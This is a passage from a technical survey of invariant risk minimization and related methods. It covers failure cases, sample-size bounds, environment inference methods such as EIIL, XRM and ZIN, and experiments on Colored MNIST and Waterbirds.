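Almost all the training data lie inside the balls. With 100 spurious features, an example's distance from its class mean is close to √100, or 10. For k = 2 the radius is 14.1, and by the theorem the share of training examples outside the balls is at most e^(−12.5), which is less than four in a million. A training set of 60,000 examples would usually have none outside.

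This also makes the penalty tiny. Inside the balls, the spurious features are all 0, so changing their weights in the head does not affect the risk, and the weights on the invariant features are already optimal. Only examples outside the balls contribute to the gradient. Because the penalty squares the gradient, its bound contains the square of their share, about 10⁻¹¹ here. The rest of the bound depends on k, the number of spurious features and the size of their class means. The share shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows.

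Suppose every spurious feature has class means of about ±1 in training and ∓3 in a new environment. The new class means are about 20 away from the centre of the nearest ball, and a typical new example is about 22 away, well outside it. The model applies ERM's weights to these examples, although the relation between the spurious features and the label has reversed. The theorem gives an accuracy of at most about 2.5% when the reversal is strong enough. An exact reversal of a training environment, from ±1 to ∓1, would not cause this failure, because the new examples would fall inside the balls drawn for the opposite class.

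The theorem proves that a nearly optimal value of the penalised objective does not guarantee recovery, but it does not show that training would find this predictor. A network would have to learn where the balls end from data that almost never fall outside them. The argument isn't specific to IRM, since a flexible model can match any predictor on the training data and do anything elsewhere. A guarantee for networks would therefore need an assumption about which functions training tends to produce.

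### Why overlap between environments matters

The construction needs a region of inputs that are rare in training but common at test time. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which allows the representation to memorise the training environments. In their two-bit problem, all four possible inputs occur in every environment, so there are no unseen inputs on which the model could follow a different rule.

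*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* argues that we should expect little overlap in high dimensions. If the class means of each environment come from a Gaussian distribution, the distance between two environments grows with √d_s, so even a moderately different environment can lie outside the balls. The paper adds that if the training environments covered the whole space of environments, ERM or worst-case training would do as well as IRM.

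That last point is true of covering the environments themselves, but ruling out the construction only requires covering the feature values, which is much weaker than having seen every relation between those features and the label. The training environments in Colored MNIST contain every combination of digit class and colour, but colour does not usually predict the wrong label in any of them. Ideal IRM succeeds on this dataset and ERM fails.

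### How much data IRM and ERM need

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares ERM and IRM on finite samples. Its version of IRM minimises the training risk among models whose estimated IRMv1 penalty is at most τ. The bounds below hold with probability at least 1 − δ when the learner chooses among H models. Here L bounds the loss, L′ bounds the gradient of the loss with respect to the scalar head, and ν is the permitted excess risk.

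| Type of shift | Examples sufficient for ERM | Examples sufficient for IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Only the inputs' distribution changes | (8L²/ν²) log(2H/δ) | the larger of (8L²/ν²) log(4H/δ) and (16L′⁴/τ²) log(2/δ) |
| Spurious features are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it | no number is enough | (16L′⁴/τ²) log(2H/δ) |

In the first row, the average label given the full input is the same in every environment, so both methods converge to the same predictor. With a million candidate models, a failure probability of 5%, L = L′ = 1 and ν = τ = 0.1, the bound is about 14,000 examples for ERM and 14,600 for IRM. Because these are upper bounds, their similarity suggests but does not prove that neither method has a clear advantage.

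In the second row, ERM keeps using the spurious features even with infinite data. With the same values, about 28,000 examples are enough to bring IRM's weights within a squared distance of 0.1 of the desired weights. Halving τ quadruples this number of examples.

This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The data must follow a linear or polynomial model, and the candidates must include the desired predictor and exclude the zero predictor. The environments must also satisfy a condition that implies Arjovsky and colleagues' general position for representations of rank 1, which takes about 40 environments for 20 features. For polynomials of degree p in n inputs, the number of environments grows with nᵖ. Without these assumptions, the bound depends on how close any model's true penalty is to the threshold τ, because the sample must be enough to tell which side of τ each penalty is on.

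The paper compares IRM and ERM on variants of Colored MNIST, with training sets of 1,000 to 60,000 images. In the covariate-shift variant, the digit determines the label, and the colour matches the label only because the designers kept more of the matching images. IRM and ERM had similar test errors on this variant. IRM did better on the original version, where colour is an effect of the label.

In a third variant, the colour indicates whether the label was flipped. Colour alone does not predict the label, but it helps a model that also reads the digit to correct for the noise. When this relation reversed in the test environment, ERM's error was about 70% and IRM's about 45%. IRM therefore did better than ERM, but it was only slightly better than guessing and well short of the 25% error of an ideal digit-only model. The paper suggests that handling this kind of shift may require more data.

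### When sampling noise leaves only the zero predictor

Kamath and colleagues imitate finite samples in the two-bit problem by changing the noise levels slightly:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit noise, exact; perturbed | 25%; 24.5% | 25%; 25.5% | 25%; 25.1% |
| Colour noise, exact; perturbed | 10%; 10.5% | 20%; 19.5% | 30%; 30.2% |

An error of half a percentage point in the digit noise is typical of a sample of 7,500 examples.

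In the exact environments, the predictor 0.5X₁ satisfies the constraint, where X₁ is the digit bit. In the perturbed environments, the best multiples of X₁ are 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, so no single non-zero multiple is optimal in all three. Adding colour gives the predictor two weights, but they must satisfy three equations, and only zero weights do. IRMv1 with an infinite penalty therefore returns the predictor that always outputs 0. In a real sample, the ideal constraint may have no solution, because base rates would also differ slightly between environments and even a constant representation would fail.

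A finite penalty weight λ in the right range avoids this problem. In the perturbed environments, the predictor 0.5X₁ has a total penalty of 0.000051, and its total risk is 0.374 lower than that of the zero predictor. It therefore has a lower objective than the zero predictor when λ is below about 7,300, and a lower objective than the ERM predictor when λ is above about 40. Kamath and colleagues find that IRMv1 gives similar results on the exact and perturbed environments for small λ, but at larger λ the perturbed solution switches abruptly to the zero predictor.

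The upper limit on λ grows in proportion to n, the number of examples per environment, because errors in the estimated averages shrink as 1/√n and the penalty they create for the intended predictor shrinks as 1/n. With 100 times as much data, the limit would be about 730,000. A fixed λ would still allow some reliance on colour even with unlimited data. To approach exact invariance, λ has to grow with n, but more slowly than n.

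Noise can also make a real violation of the invariance constraint hard to detect. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proves that when training environments are very similar and spurious features allow a low training loss, a predictor that uses those features can satisfy a relaxed version of IRMv1's constraint. The penalty may be small in training but large in the test environment.

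The two-bit problem with colour noise of 20% and 25% shows how much data it can take to detect such a predictor. ERM's true slope in the first environment is 0.0013, but the standard error of the slope estimated from 10,000 examples is 0.0034. Sampling noise then adds more than six times the true squared slope to a penalty computed on the whole sample. Multiplying slopes from separate batches removes this bias but not the uncertainty. It would take about 260,000 examples in that environment for the slope to be twice its standard error.

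### Networks that fit the training set perfectly

A large network can fit every training label, including randomly flipped ones, by memorising individual images. Suppose it gives log-odds of +10 to every training image with label 1 and −10 to every image with label 0. The predicted probabilities then differ from the labels by about 0.000045, and the IRMv1 penalty is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ in each environment, whatever features the network uses. With squared error and an exact fit, the penalty is zero.

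Checking sufficiency on the training set fails for the same reason. The network's score determines every training label, so the environment adds no information about the labels.

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that IRMv1 can converge to the same classifier as ordinary training (ERM) when a linear model can separate the training classes. They add a small penalty on the size of the weights to the IRMv1 objective and let this penalty's strength go to zero. With logistic loss, the classifier converges to the one with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training example. ERM with the same kind of weight penalty has the same limit.

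Their main theorem covers every learning rule that fits the training data with a positive margin. The inputs are Gaussian with mean y(μ_c + θμ_s), where y is the label, μ_c the invariant direction and μ_s the spurious one. There are two training environments, with θ = 1 in the first and a different value in the second. The robust error is the worst error over all θ from −1 to 1. For suitable signal strengths and a high enough dimension, each of these statements holds with probability at least 99%:

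- A two-stage method that does not fit the training set exactly has a robust error below any chosen target.
- A simple average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, separates the training data.
- Any classifier learned from the data that separates them with at least a given margin has a robust error of 50% or more.

A classifier that uses only μ_c can also separate the training data, but no algorithm can reliably tell it from the many others that do. The proof works as follows:

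1. The directions μ_c and μ_s are random and the dimension is very high. Any part of the classifier's weights outside the span of the training inputs therefore has almost no effect on its use of either direction.
2. Within that span, the weights are a combination of the training examples. To separate the first environment's examples by the required margin, the classifier has to give them enough total weight, which brings in μ_s.
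3. If the classifier's response to μ_s is at least as large as its response to μ_c, the two cancel or reverse at θ = −1, and its error there is at least 50%.

The theorem proves that such problems exist, not that every large model fails. With 500 examples in each environment, θ in the second environment must be above about −0.01, so the spurious relation must not reverse in training. The spurious signal may also have to be much stronger than the invariant one. By the paper's formulas, the theorem covers signals of similar strength and every value of θ only if the first environment has more than 4,600 times as many examples as the second.

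The two-stage method avoids the problem by applying the invariance constraint to only two weights, using fresh data. It first averages the label-weighted inputs in each environment, using half the data. If θ is 1 in the first environment and ½ in the second, these averages are roughly μ_c + μ_s and μ_c + ½μ_s. Subtracting half the first average from the second leaves ½μ_c. The method finds this combination on the other half of the data by requiring positive examples to have the same average score in both environments.

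In simulations with 800 examples in one environment and 100 in the other, IRMv1 and four other methods clearly outperformed ERM in low dimensions. As the dimension rose, these methods fitted the training set perfectly and lost this advantage, and IRMv1's results became almost identical to ERM's. The two-stage method did not fit the training set perfectly and kept a low robust error.

### Conflict between the risk and the penalty

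Reducing the penalty often increases the training risk. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* treats the two as separate objectives and looks for predictors that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other predictor is at least as good on both and better on one.

In the failure case for IRMv1, the intended digit predictor is not Pareto optimal for average risk and the IRMv1 penalty. With 10% digit noise and colour noise of 11% and 40%, the digit predictor and the false solution both have zero penalty, but the false solution has lower average risk. No choice of λ or training schedule can make the digit predictor Pareto optimal.

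The paper adds a third objective, the variance of the risk across environments, taken from the V-REx method. The digit predictor has a risk of 0.18 in both environments, while the false solution has a risk of 0.12 in one and 0.22 in the other, so the variance distinguishes them. The paper proves that, in two-bit problems with constant digit noise, a predictor satisfies both invariance conditions exactly when it satisfies ideal IRM.

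This fix assumes that the intended predictor is equally accurate in every environment. In the three-variable example its accuracy varies, so the variance objective would penalise X₁, the intended feature.

A further problem is how to combine the objectives. Minimising a weighted sum cannot reach every Pareto-optimal predictor, because some may lie on a part of the trade-off curve that bends the wrong way. PAIR, the paper's method, trains with ERM first and then adjusts the weights at every step to stay close to a chosen balance. These are its test accuracies:

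| Method | Original Colored MNIST | Version based on IRMv1's failure case |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| IRMv1 and V-REx, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| PAIR | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Best possible from the digit | 75% | 90% |

V-REx alone accounts for most of the improvement over IRMv1 in the failure case, and PAIR adds less than one percentage point on either dataset. In Kamath and colleagues' calculation, the exact ERM and IRMv1 solutions also classify 90% of the failure-case images correctly, so the networks did worse than the theory predicts. One likely reason is that digits are harder for a network to recognise than colours.

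Optimisation can be difficult even in linear problems. In simulations from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* with three invariant and six spurious dimensions, IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution unless λ and the learning rate were carefully tuned. With tuned settings, IRM matched ERM when there were few environments and did much better when there were more than six, as the linear theorem predicts. With exactly six environments, it sometimes found the invariant solution even though a spurious predictor has a better objective value. The paper attributes this to the spurious solution being a single point in that case, which the optimiser may miss.

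### The features present at the start

Arjovsky and colleagues warned that the penalty is non-convex for general representations, so the starting point can decide which solution training reaches. Consider predictors of the form uX₁ in the two-bit version of the original Colored MNIST. In each environment the penalty is

u²(u − 0.5)².

The penalty is zero at u = 0 and at the intended value u = 0.5, with a peak of 0.0039 halfway between. Moving from 0 to 0.5 lowers the risk by 0.125, but with λ = 10,000 the peak adds 39 to the objective, so a model that starts near 0 gets stuck at about u = 0.0001. This could explain why people usually train with ERM before turning on the penalty.

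A small penalty therefore does not show that a network has learned anything useful. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) studies IRMv1 in a convolutional network with and without ERM pretraining. It tracks both the slope in the penalty and how strongly the network's filters align with the invariant and spurious features.

*Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) tested nine methods on Colored MNIST after 0 to 250 epochs of ERM pretraining, with five penalty weights. It used test accuracy to choose the weight and the stopping point, which gave every method an unfair advantage. All nine still failed when trained from random initialisation. Pretraining helped, but too much could lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and the best amount differed between methods.

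Zhang and colleagues then started six methods from a network that used only the digit, because it had been trained on images without the colour. Further training made the networks rely more on colour, even with the largest penalty weight they considered. They suggest that the constraints may have false solutions or that the penalties may be too weak. False solutions are less likely to explain the result for IRMv1, because its infinite-penalty limit selects the digit at this level of label noise. A finite penalty or overfitting to the training images would be enough to cause the change.

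Their remedy, called Bonsai, builds a varied set of features before applying any invariance method:

1. Train a model and divide the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new model to minimise its worst loss over these groups. A model that relied on the same features as the first would do badly on the second group.
3. Repeat, adding the new groups each time.
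4. Train one network to reproduce the predictions of all these models, each with its own linear head on a shared representation.

The table shows test accuracy on Colored MNIST for three methods. Spectral decoupling is designed to stop easily learned features from crowding out others, and does not use environment labels.

| Method | Random start | ERM start | Bonsai start |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% |
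| V-REx | 53.1% | 69.3% | 70.3% |
| Spectral decoupling | 49.8% | 65.5% | 69.8% |

From a random initialisation, IRMv1, V-REx and spectral decoupling all had accuracy close to chance. Most of the gain came from starting with useful features, and ERM pretraining was often enough to provide them. Compared with ERM pretraining, Bonsai clearly helped spectral decoupling, made little difference to V-REx and was slightly worse for IRMv1.

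### Refitting the last layer

If ERM has already learned the intended features, we may only need to change how the last layer uses them. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson found that retraining only the last layer can be enough to make a network robust to spurious correlations.

The result depends on the data used to refit the linear head. Suppose a representation contains both the digit and the colour from the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. Refitting the head with ERM on the original training environments gives weights of 0.29 on the digit and 0.60 on the colour, so the prediction still follows the colour. If the colour agrees with the label only half the time in the refitting data, the weights become 0.5 on the digit and 0 on the colour, but collecting such data requires knowing which feature is spurious.

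An invariance constraint on the last layer uses environment labels instead. With fixed features and few weights, the model cannot memorise the training set, so the constraint can still affect what the model learns. Wald and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, using features from a fixed, pretrained network and treating land and water backgrounds as the two groups. They wanted the classifier to miss positive examples equally often on both backgrounds. Penalising the difference worked for an ordinary linear classifier until it had about 1,000 features and fitted the training set perfectly, after which the penalty had no effect. In the two-stage version, which trains one classifier per background and then fits only two weights to combine them, the penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. The network had never trained on Waterbirds, so this experiment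 does not show whether ERM training on those images would have preserved the features of the birds.

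## Inferring environments when the data carry no environment labels

The methods described so far require an environment label for each training example. Many datasets don't have these labels, and when they do record a hospital or a date, the spurious features may vary with something else. Several methods therefore create environments from the inputs and target labels alone. They can match methods that use environment labels, but only by assuming something about which features are spurious, because the pooled data cannot determine this.

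### Finding the worst split for a reference model

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* introduced a method called EIIL, which has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM on the pooled data.
2. Keep this model fixed and give each example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments. Adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
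3. Assign the examples to environments according to these probabilities, and train a new model from scratch with an invariant learning method.

Step 2 reverses the usual search and looks for environments across which a given model is as far from invariant as possible.

Creager and colleagues consider a binary label y, a binary spurious feature z and a reference model that uses only z. They show that sufficiency fails most when one environment contains the examples with y = z and the other contains those with y ≠ z (Proposition 1). When z = 1, the label is then always 1 in the first environment and always 0 in the second, and when z = 0 the reverse holds. The sufficiency gap is therefore 1, its maximum, whereas the environments supplied with Colored MNIST give a colour-only model a gap of 0.1.

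Splitting Colored MNIST in this way separates the images whose colour matches the label from those whose colour does not. The digit is still right 75% of the time in both environments, because it errs independently of the colour. For the colour-only predictor 0.7X₂, the IRMv1 penalty rises from 0.010 with the original environments to 1.46. (The penalty does not track sufficiency in general, but both are large here.)

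Without environment labels, EIIL reached a test accuracy of 68.4% on Colored MNIST, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM. EIIL's lead over IRM is about the size of the reported uncertainties.

This success depends on a reference model that relies on colour. If it relied on the digit, step 2 would separate the images whose digit matches the label from the rest. The digit would then always match the label in one environment and never in the other. The colour would match the label 85% of the time in both, so an invariant learner would discard the digit and keep the colour.

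Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the share of flipped labels. Colour matches the label 85% of the time on average, so it predicts the label better than the digit does once more than 15% of labels are flipped.

| Label noise | Test accuracy of EIIL |
|---|---|
| Above 20% | Equal to or better than IRM with the original environments |
| 10% to 20% | Worse than IRM, better than ERM |
| Below 10% | Poor, while ERM does well because it has learned the digit |

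With a hand-coded reference model that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

### Getting a reference model that relies on the spurious feature

On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% with ERM to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for a method given the true group labels. The final learner was GroupDRO, not IRM, so the result is evidence that the inferred environments are useful, but not that an invariance constraint works on these images.

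ERM fits the Waterbirds training set perfectly, which leaves little variation for step 2 to exploit. Creager and colleagues got better environments from partially trained reference models, and suspect that networks learn easy features such as background colour first. Deciding when to stop training then usually requires validation data with group labels. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, object that these labels are the information the method is supposed to infer. In their comparison, EIIL's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 78.7% with a group-labelled validation set and 64.5% without one, slightly below ERM's 66.4%.

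XRM trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. When a network misclassifies an example from the other half, XRM may replace that example's label with the network's prediction. With two classes, it does so with probability 2p − 1, where p is the network's confidence in that prediction, so at 90% confidence XRM replaces the label 80% of the time. The changed labels push both networks towards the easiest feature. XRM then splits the data into two environments, one with every example that either network misclassifies and one with the rest. It chooses its hyperparameters by counting changed labels, so it needs no group labels.

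With GroupDRO as the final learner, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.1% with XRM's environments and 86.5% with human annotations. Averaged over four common benchmarks, the two accuracies were almost equal, at 80.4% and 80.6% respectively.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) avoids early stopping in another way. A fully trained network classifies most examples by a shared rule but fits the exceptions individually. A fixed perturbation of the input therefore changes its predictions far more often on the exceptions than on the other examples. Rebalancing the training data with the exceptions found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

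### Why pooled data are not enough

These methods all treat the feature that a network learns most readily as the spurious one. Lin and colleagues prove in *ZIN* that some such assumption is unavoidable. They compare two ways of generating images of coloured digits:

| | Digit matches label (first; second environment) | Colour matches label (first; second environment) |
|---|---|---|
| Digit causes the label | 75%; 75% | 80%; 90% |
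| Colour causes the label | 80%; 70% | 85%; 85% |

If the environments are equally large, pooling them gives the same data in both cases. Digit and colour both match the label in 63.75% of images, only the colour matches in 21.25%, only the digit in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm given only the pooled data cannot tell the two cases apart, yet it should use the digit in one and the colour in the other.

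Lin and colleagues trained several methods on both versions. In each test environment, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Test accuracy, digit invariant | Test accuracy, colour invariant |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Pezeshki and colleagues found the same pattern with XRM, which reached 71% when the digit was invariant and 57% when the colour was invariant. They accept that XRM suits only problems where the model should ignore the easiest feature.

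For any pooled distribution in which the spurious features are related to the label, the general proof constructs a second process. This process draws the spurious features first, then the label given them, and finally the original invariant features given both. The joint distribution is unchanged, but the formerly spurious features now cause the label. The argument holds for any amount of data, so a larger sample would not help.

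### Auxiliary variables that restore identification

Lin and colleagues add a further variable Z to each example, such as the time or place of collection. Their method learns a function ρ(Z) that divides the examples into environments, and learns features that remain invariant under the worst such division. It penalises features by how much the risk falls when each environment has its own head instead of sharing one.

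With cross-entropy, two conditions on Z allow this method to identify the invariant features X_v:

1. H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every function ρ. The invariant features must satisfy environment sufficiency however Z divides the data.
2. For each spurious feature X_k, some ρ makes H(Y | X_k) − H(Y | X_k, ρ(Z)) larger than a fixed positive constant. At least one division must reveal that the feature is unstable.

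The theorem applies to selecting features from a list. It assumes that the head is flexible enough, that every feature adds some information about the label, and that adding another feature never hides the instability of a spurious one. The last assumption fails when the invariant features fully determine the label, as in the earlier example of a noiseless copy.

Both conditions are also necessary under similar assumptions. If the first fails, the objective selects a set that omits some invariant features. If the second fails, the selected set includes a spurious feature. Zhou and colleagues likewise find that no amount of data is enough to identify the invariant subspace when spurious features do not vary between environments. The proof that the second condition is necessary also assumes that features that pass individually also pass jointly. Kamath and colleagues' example with two three-valued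 features violates this assumption.

In experiments, ZIN usually did better than EIIL:

| Task and measure | Auxiliary variables | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM with given environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, worst accuracy | Time | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| Smiling in CelebA, worst accuracy | Seven facial annotations | 47.6% | 50.5% | 67.3% | 75.0% |
| Land cover, accuracy in Africa | Location | 58.3% | 64.8% | 66.1% | not reported |
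| House prices, worst squared error | Year of construction | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

ZIN's performance depended on the choice of Z. With only one facial annotation, ZIN did no better than ERM on CelebA. On land cover, using climate variables instead of location reduced accuracy to 62.5%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the information that climate carries about the label. One of the seven CelebA annotations, high cheekbones, may also violate the first condition, since smiling changes how a person's cheeks look.

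### Splits that destroy the invariance

Peters and colleagues allow data from a single source to be split on any variable that the label does not affect, directly or indirectly, such as one fixed before the label. Once the direct causes of the label are known, such a variable adds no information about it, so the causes remain invariant. The variable can itself be a direct cause, because their condition holds all the direct causes fixed. Lin and colleagues also exclude direct causes of the label as auxiliary variables, because a cause missing from the features would add information about the label.

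Splitting the data into environments by an effect of the label can make even a true cause of the label look spurious. Suppose smoking is the only cause of a disease, which affects 20% of smokers, and that 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people cough. If we put people who cough in one environment and everyone else in another, 50% of smokers in the first environment have the disease, but only 6% in the second. Smoking fails the invariance test, although its effect on the disease is the same for everyone.

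Splitting on the label is the extreme case, because the environment then determines the label. ZIN's first condition fails if ρ can depend on the label or can assign each example separately. EIIL assigns examples separately, but it fixes the environments before it trains the final model. The intended features therefore need to be invariant only across that one split, as the digit is in Colored MNIST.

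Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, work out when this happens. They assume that the invariant and spurious features are independent given the label, and that the split depends only on the label and the spurious features. The invariant features then satisfy class-conditional matching across the groups. Like the tumour shadow at two hospitals, an informative invariant feature therefore passes only if the groups also have the same label proportions, a requirement Chen and colleagues call label balance. Colored MNIST meets it because the two labels are equally common and colour is equally reliable for both. Waterbirds comes close. By Pezeshki and colleagues' figures, one kind of bird makes up about 77% of the pictures where bird and background match and about 80% of the others.

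The two groups that EIIL inferred in MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, had very different label balances. The ratio of label 0 to label 1 was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. A feature three times as common with label 0 as with label 1 in both groups would then indicate label 0 with a probability of 90% in the first and 34% in the second. An invariant learner would reject this feature even if it were sound. Label weighting of the kind Wang and Veitch use fixes this problem.

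A balanced split can still miss a spurious feature. Suppose images have a spurious colour and a less reliable spurious patch. A reference model that uses both predicts from the colour whenever they disagree, so its errors are the images whose colour doesn't match the label. The patch matches the label equally often among the model's errors and its correct predictions, so it appears invariant.

Chen and colleagues' method, SCILL, divides the examples by the reference model's score until score and label appear unrelated within each group, and then balances the labels by weighting. On digits with a spurious colour and patch, where a digit-only model would reach 75%, the test accuracies with an IRMv1 penalty were:

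| Data used to choose settings | ERM | EIIL | SCILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data like the training data | 50.6% | 50.6% | 62.5% |
| Data like the test data | 54.5% | 63.6% | 67.5% |

Trained on MNLI and tested on sentences where word overlap is misleading, SCILL reached 69.1% and EIIL 65.4%, with settings chosen on ordinary validation data. It is unclear how much the invariance penalty contributes. With an ideal reference model, the weighted data contain no relation between the spurious features and the label, so ERM on those data would also ignore those features. The main ablations remove the weights but not the penalty.

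### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) learns environments as data transformations, which IRM, GroupDRO and other methods can then use. The choice of transformations can supply the missing assumption. For example, recolouring images of digits would help if the model is meant to rely on the digit, but would do harm if it is meant to rely on the colour.

*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) presents a method for assigning trajectories to environments when even the number of environments is unknown. The method chooses the assignment that minimises the model's risk, whereas EIIL chooses the one that most violates invariance.

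For recommendation systems, *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) reaches a conclusion similar to ZIN's. The influence of hidden environments cannot be identified without restricting the class of models. With such a restriction, the environment-sensitive part of the representation is identifiable if the observed context varies in enough independent ways.

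*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes a check on constructed environments before training. At least one input feature must share 0.05 nats or more of information with the environment, because otherwise, the paper argues, the penalty has nothing to act on. The paper also compares I(E; Y) with I(E; Ŷ), where Ŷ is an ERM model's prediction. It takes a difference near zero as a sign that the environment is related to the label only through the inputs.

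The original environments of Colored MNIST show that neither test is reliable. Each digit class and each colour is about as common in one environment as in the other, so no single feature reveals the environment, and the first test would reject a split on which IRM works. The labels are balanced as well, so both quantities in the second test are close to zero, even though colour predicts the label more reliably in one environment than in the other.

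## Experiments on whether trained models keep the intended features

IRM has often removed a model's reliance on a spurious feature when experimenters added the feature to the data and varied its reliability between training environments. On large benchmarks of naturally collected data, IRM has not consistently beaten ERM. Those benchmarks mostly report accuracy in a new environment, which is only indirect evidence of which features a model uses.

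### Measuring recovery

A model can score well in a test environment because of a spurious feature. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes a model that performed exceptionally well while relying completely on the spurious correlation in the test environment. A model can also beat ERM without learning the intended feature. In the test environment of Colored MNIST, random guesses are right 50% of the time, far more often than guesses based on colour. Accuracy also ignores predicted probabilities. In the two-bit problem where IRMv1 fails, the predictor that uses colour puts every image in the same class as the predictor that uses only the digit, so their accuracy is equal.

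Experimenters who generate their own data can check whether the learned weights match the true values for the causes and are zero for other variables. A hidden common cause complicates this check. Tang and Liu simulate data in which X₁ = H + noise and Y = X₁ + H + noise, where H is hidden. H and the noise in X₁ have equal variances within each environment, but these variances change between environments. On average, half of X₁ comes from H, so the best prediction is 1.5X₁ in every environment. An ideal invariant method would return 1.5, although the causal weight is 1.

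For a binary label, one can plot the share of examples with label 1 against the model's score, with a separate curve for each environment. If the score satisfies sufficiency, the curves coincide. Among the Colored MNIST images to which a colour-only model gives its higher score, 80% and 90% would have label 1 in the two training environments, and 10% in the test environment. For a digit-only model, the share would be 75% in all three. The curves show whether a score is invariant, but not which features produce it.

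An intervention changes one feature of an input and leaves the rest alone, for example by recolouring a digit. If the prediction changes, the model uses that feature. Interventions are the most direct test of which features a model uses, but they cover only the features the experimenter thought to change.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen feature, such as colour, from Φ(X). If it fails, Φ has probably discarded the feature. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the head may not use it. In the experiments in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, ERM and IRM share one fixed representation and differ only in the head, so a probe would give the same result for both, although they rely on the spurious features to very different degrees.

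### An invariance score from 2024

Tang and Liu proposed CRIC because they found no accepted way to assess a representation's invariance separately from its accuracy. Let q(e, e′) be the result of taking the average label at each feature value in environment e′ and averaging these values over the inputs of environment e. If the representation is invariant, q(e, e′) equals q(e, e), the average label in e. The score is

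CRIC = Σ [q(e, e′) − q(e, e)]² for Φ, divided by the same sum for the full input.

Both sums run over all pairs of training environments. A perfectly invariant representation scores 0. Tang and Liu treat ERM as using the full input, so ERM always scores 1.

Because CRIC compares only overall averages, violations at different feature values can cancel, as they do in IRMv1. In Colored MNIST, the average label is 80% for one colour and 20% for the other in the first training environment, and 90% and 10% in the second. Each colour appears on half the images, so q is 50% for every pair of environments. The numerator for colour alone is therefore 0, as it would be under perfect invariance. The denominator is also 0 by the same symmetry, so the score is undefined.

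A more serious problem is that the estimator replaces each environment's average labels with the predictions of a single trained model. It compares the model's mean prediction on inputs from e with its mean prediction on inputs from e′, reweighted to resemble those from e. With exact weights and unlimited data, these two means are equal for any model, invariant or not, so the estimated score reflects only sampling error and errors in the weights.

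Tang and Liu trained models on US stock data, treating each year as an environment. On the training years, 2014 to 2016, CRIC was 0.168 for IRMv1 and 0.021 for V-REx. On 2017 and 2018, it was 0.364 for IRMv1 and 0.135 for V-REx. They interpret values below 1 as evidence of invariant learning, but a model whose predictions were all close to 0 would also score low, whatever features it used. The low values are therefore weak evidence that the models learned invariant features.

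### The original IRM experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on simulated data that extended their three-variable example to ten causes and ten effects of the label. The three training environments had 1,000 samples each and noise scales of 0.2, 2 and 5. Eight variants covered every combination of whether a hidden common cause was present, whether the model received the variables directly or as a linear mixture, and whether the noise that changed between environments was in the label or in its effects. They chose the penalty weight λ using the third training environment rather than test data.

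IRM had the lowest error on both the causal and the non-causal weights in all eight variants. Invariant causal prediction, an earlier method that tests subsets of variables, rejected most variables, so its errors were small on the non-causal weights but large on the causal ones. Checking only whether a method had removed the spurious variables would have missed this failure.

The conditions favoured IRM. The relations were linear, the noise differed greatly between environments, and the model had to learn only 20 weights from 3,000 samples, so it had little opportunity to memorise.

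On Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks and averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from the digit | 75% | 75% |

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much IRM still relied on colour, assuming it followed the colour on a random share of images and the digit on the rest. Colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test, so accuracy on the images where the model follows colour would fall by 75 percentage points. IRM's overall accuracy fell by 3.9 points, which implies that it followed colour on about 5% of images. On the remaining images its accuracy would be about 70%, compared with 73% for the greyscale model. By this estimate, roughly half of IRM's shortfall against the greyscale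 model came from using colour and half from reading the digits less well. Overfitting could also explain part of the drop from training to test.

Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted the share of images labelled 1 against the score. The curves for the different environments were closer together for IRM than for ERM, but they still diverged at extreme scores. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that too few images had such scores for the penalty to detect the differences.

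### Reruns without selection on test data

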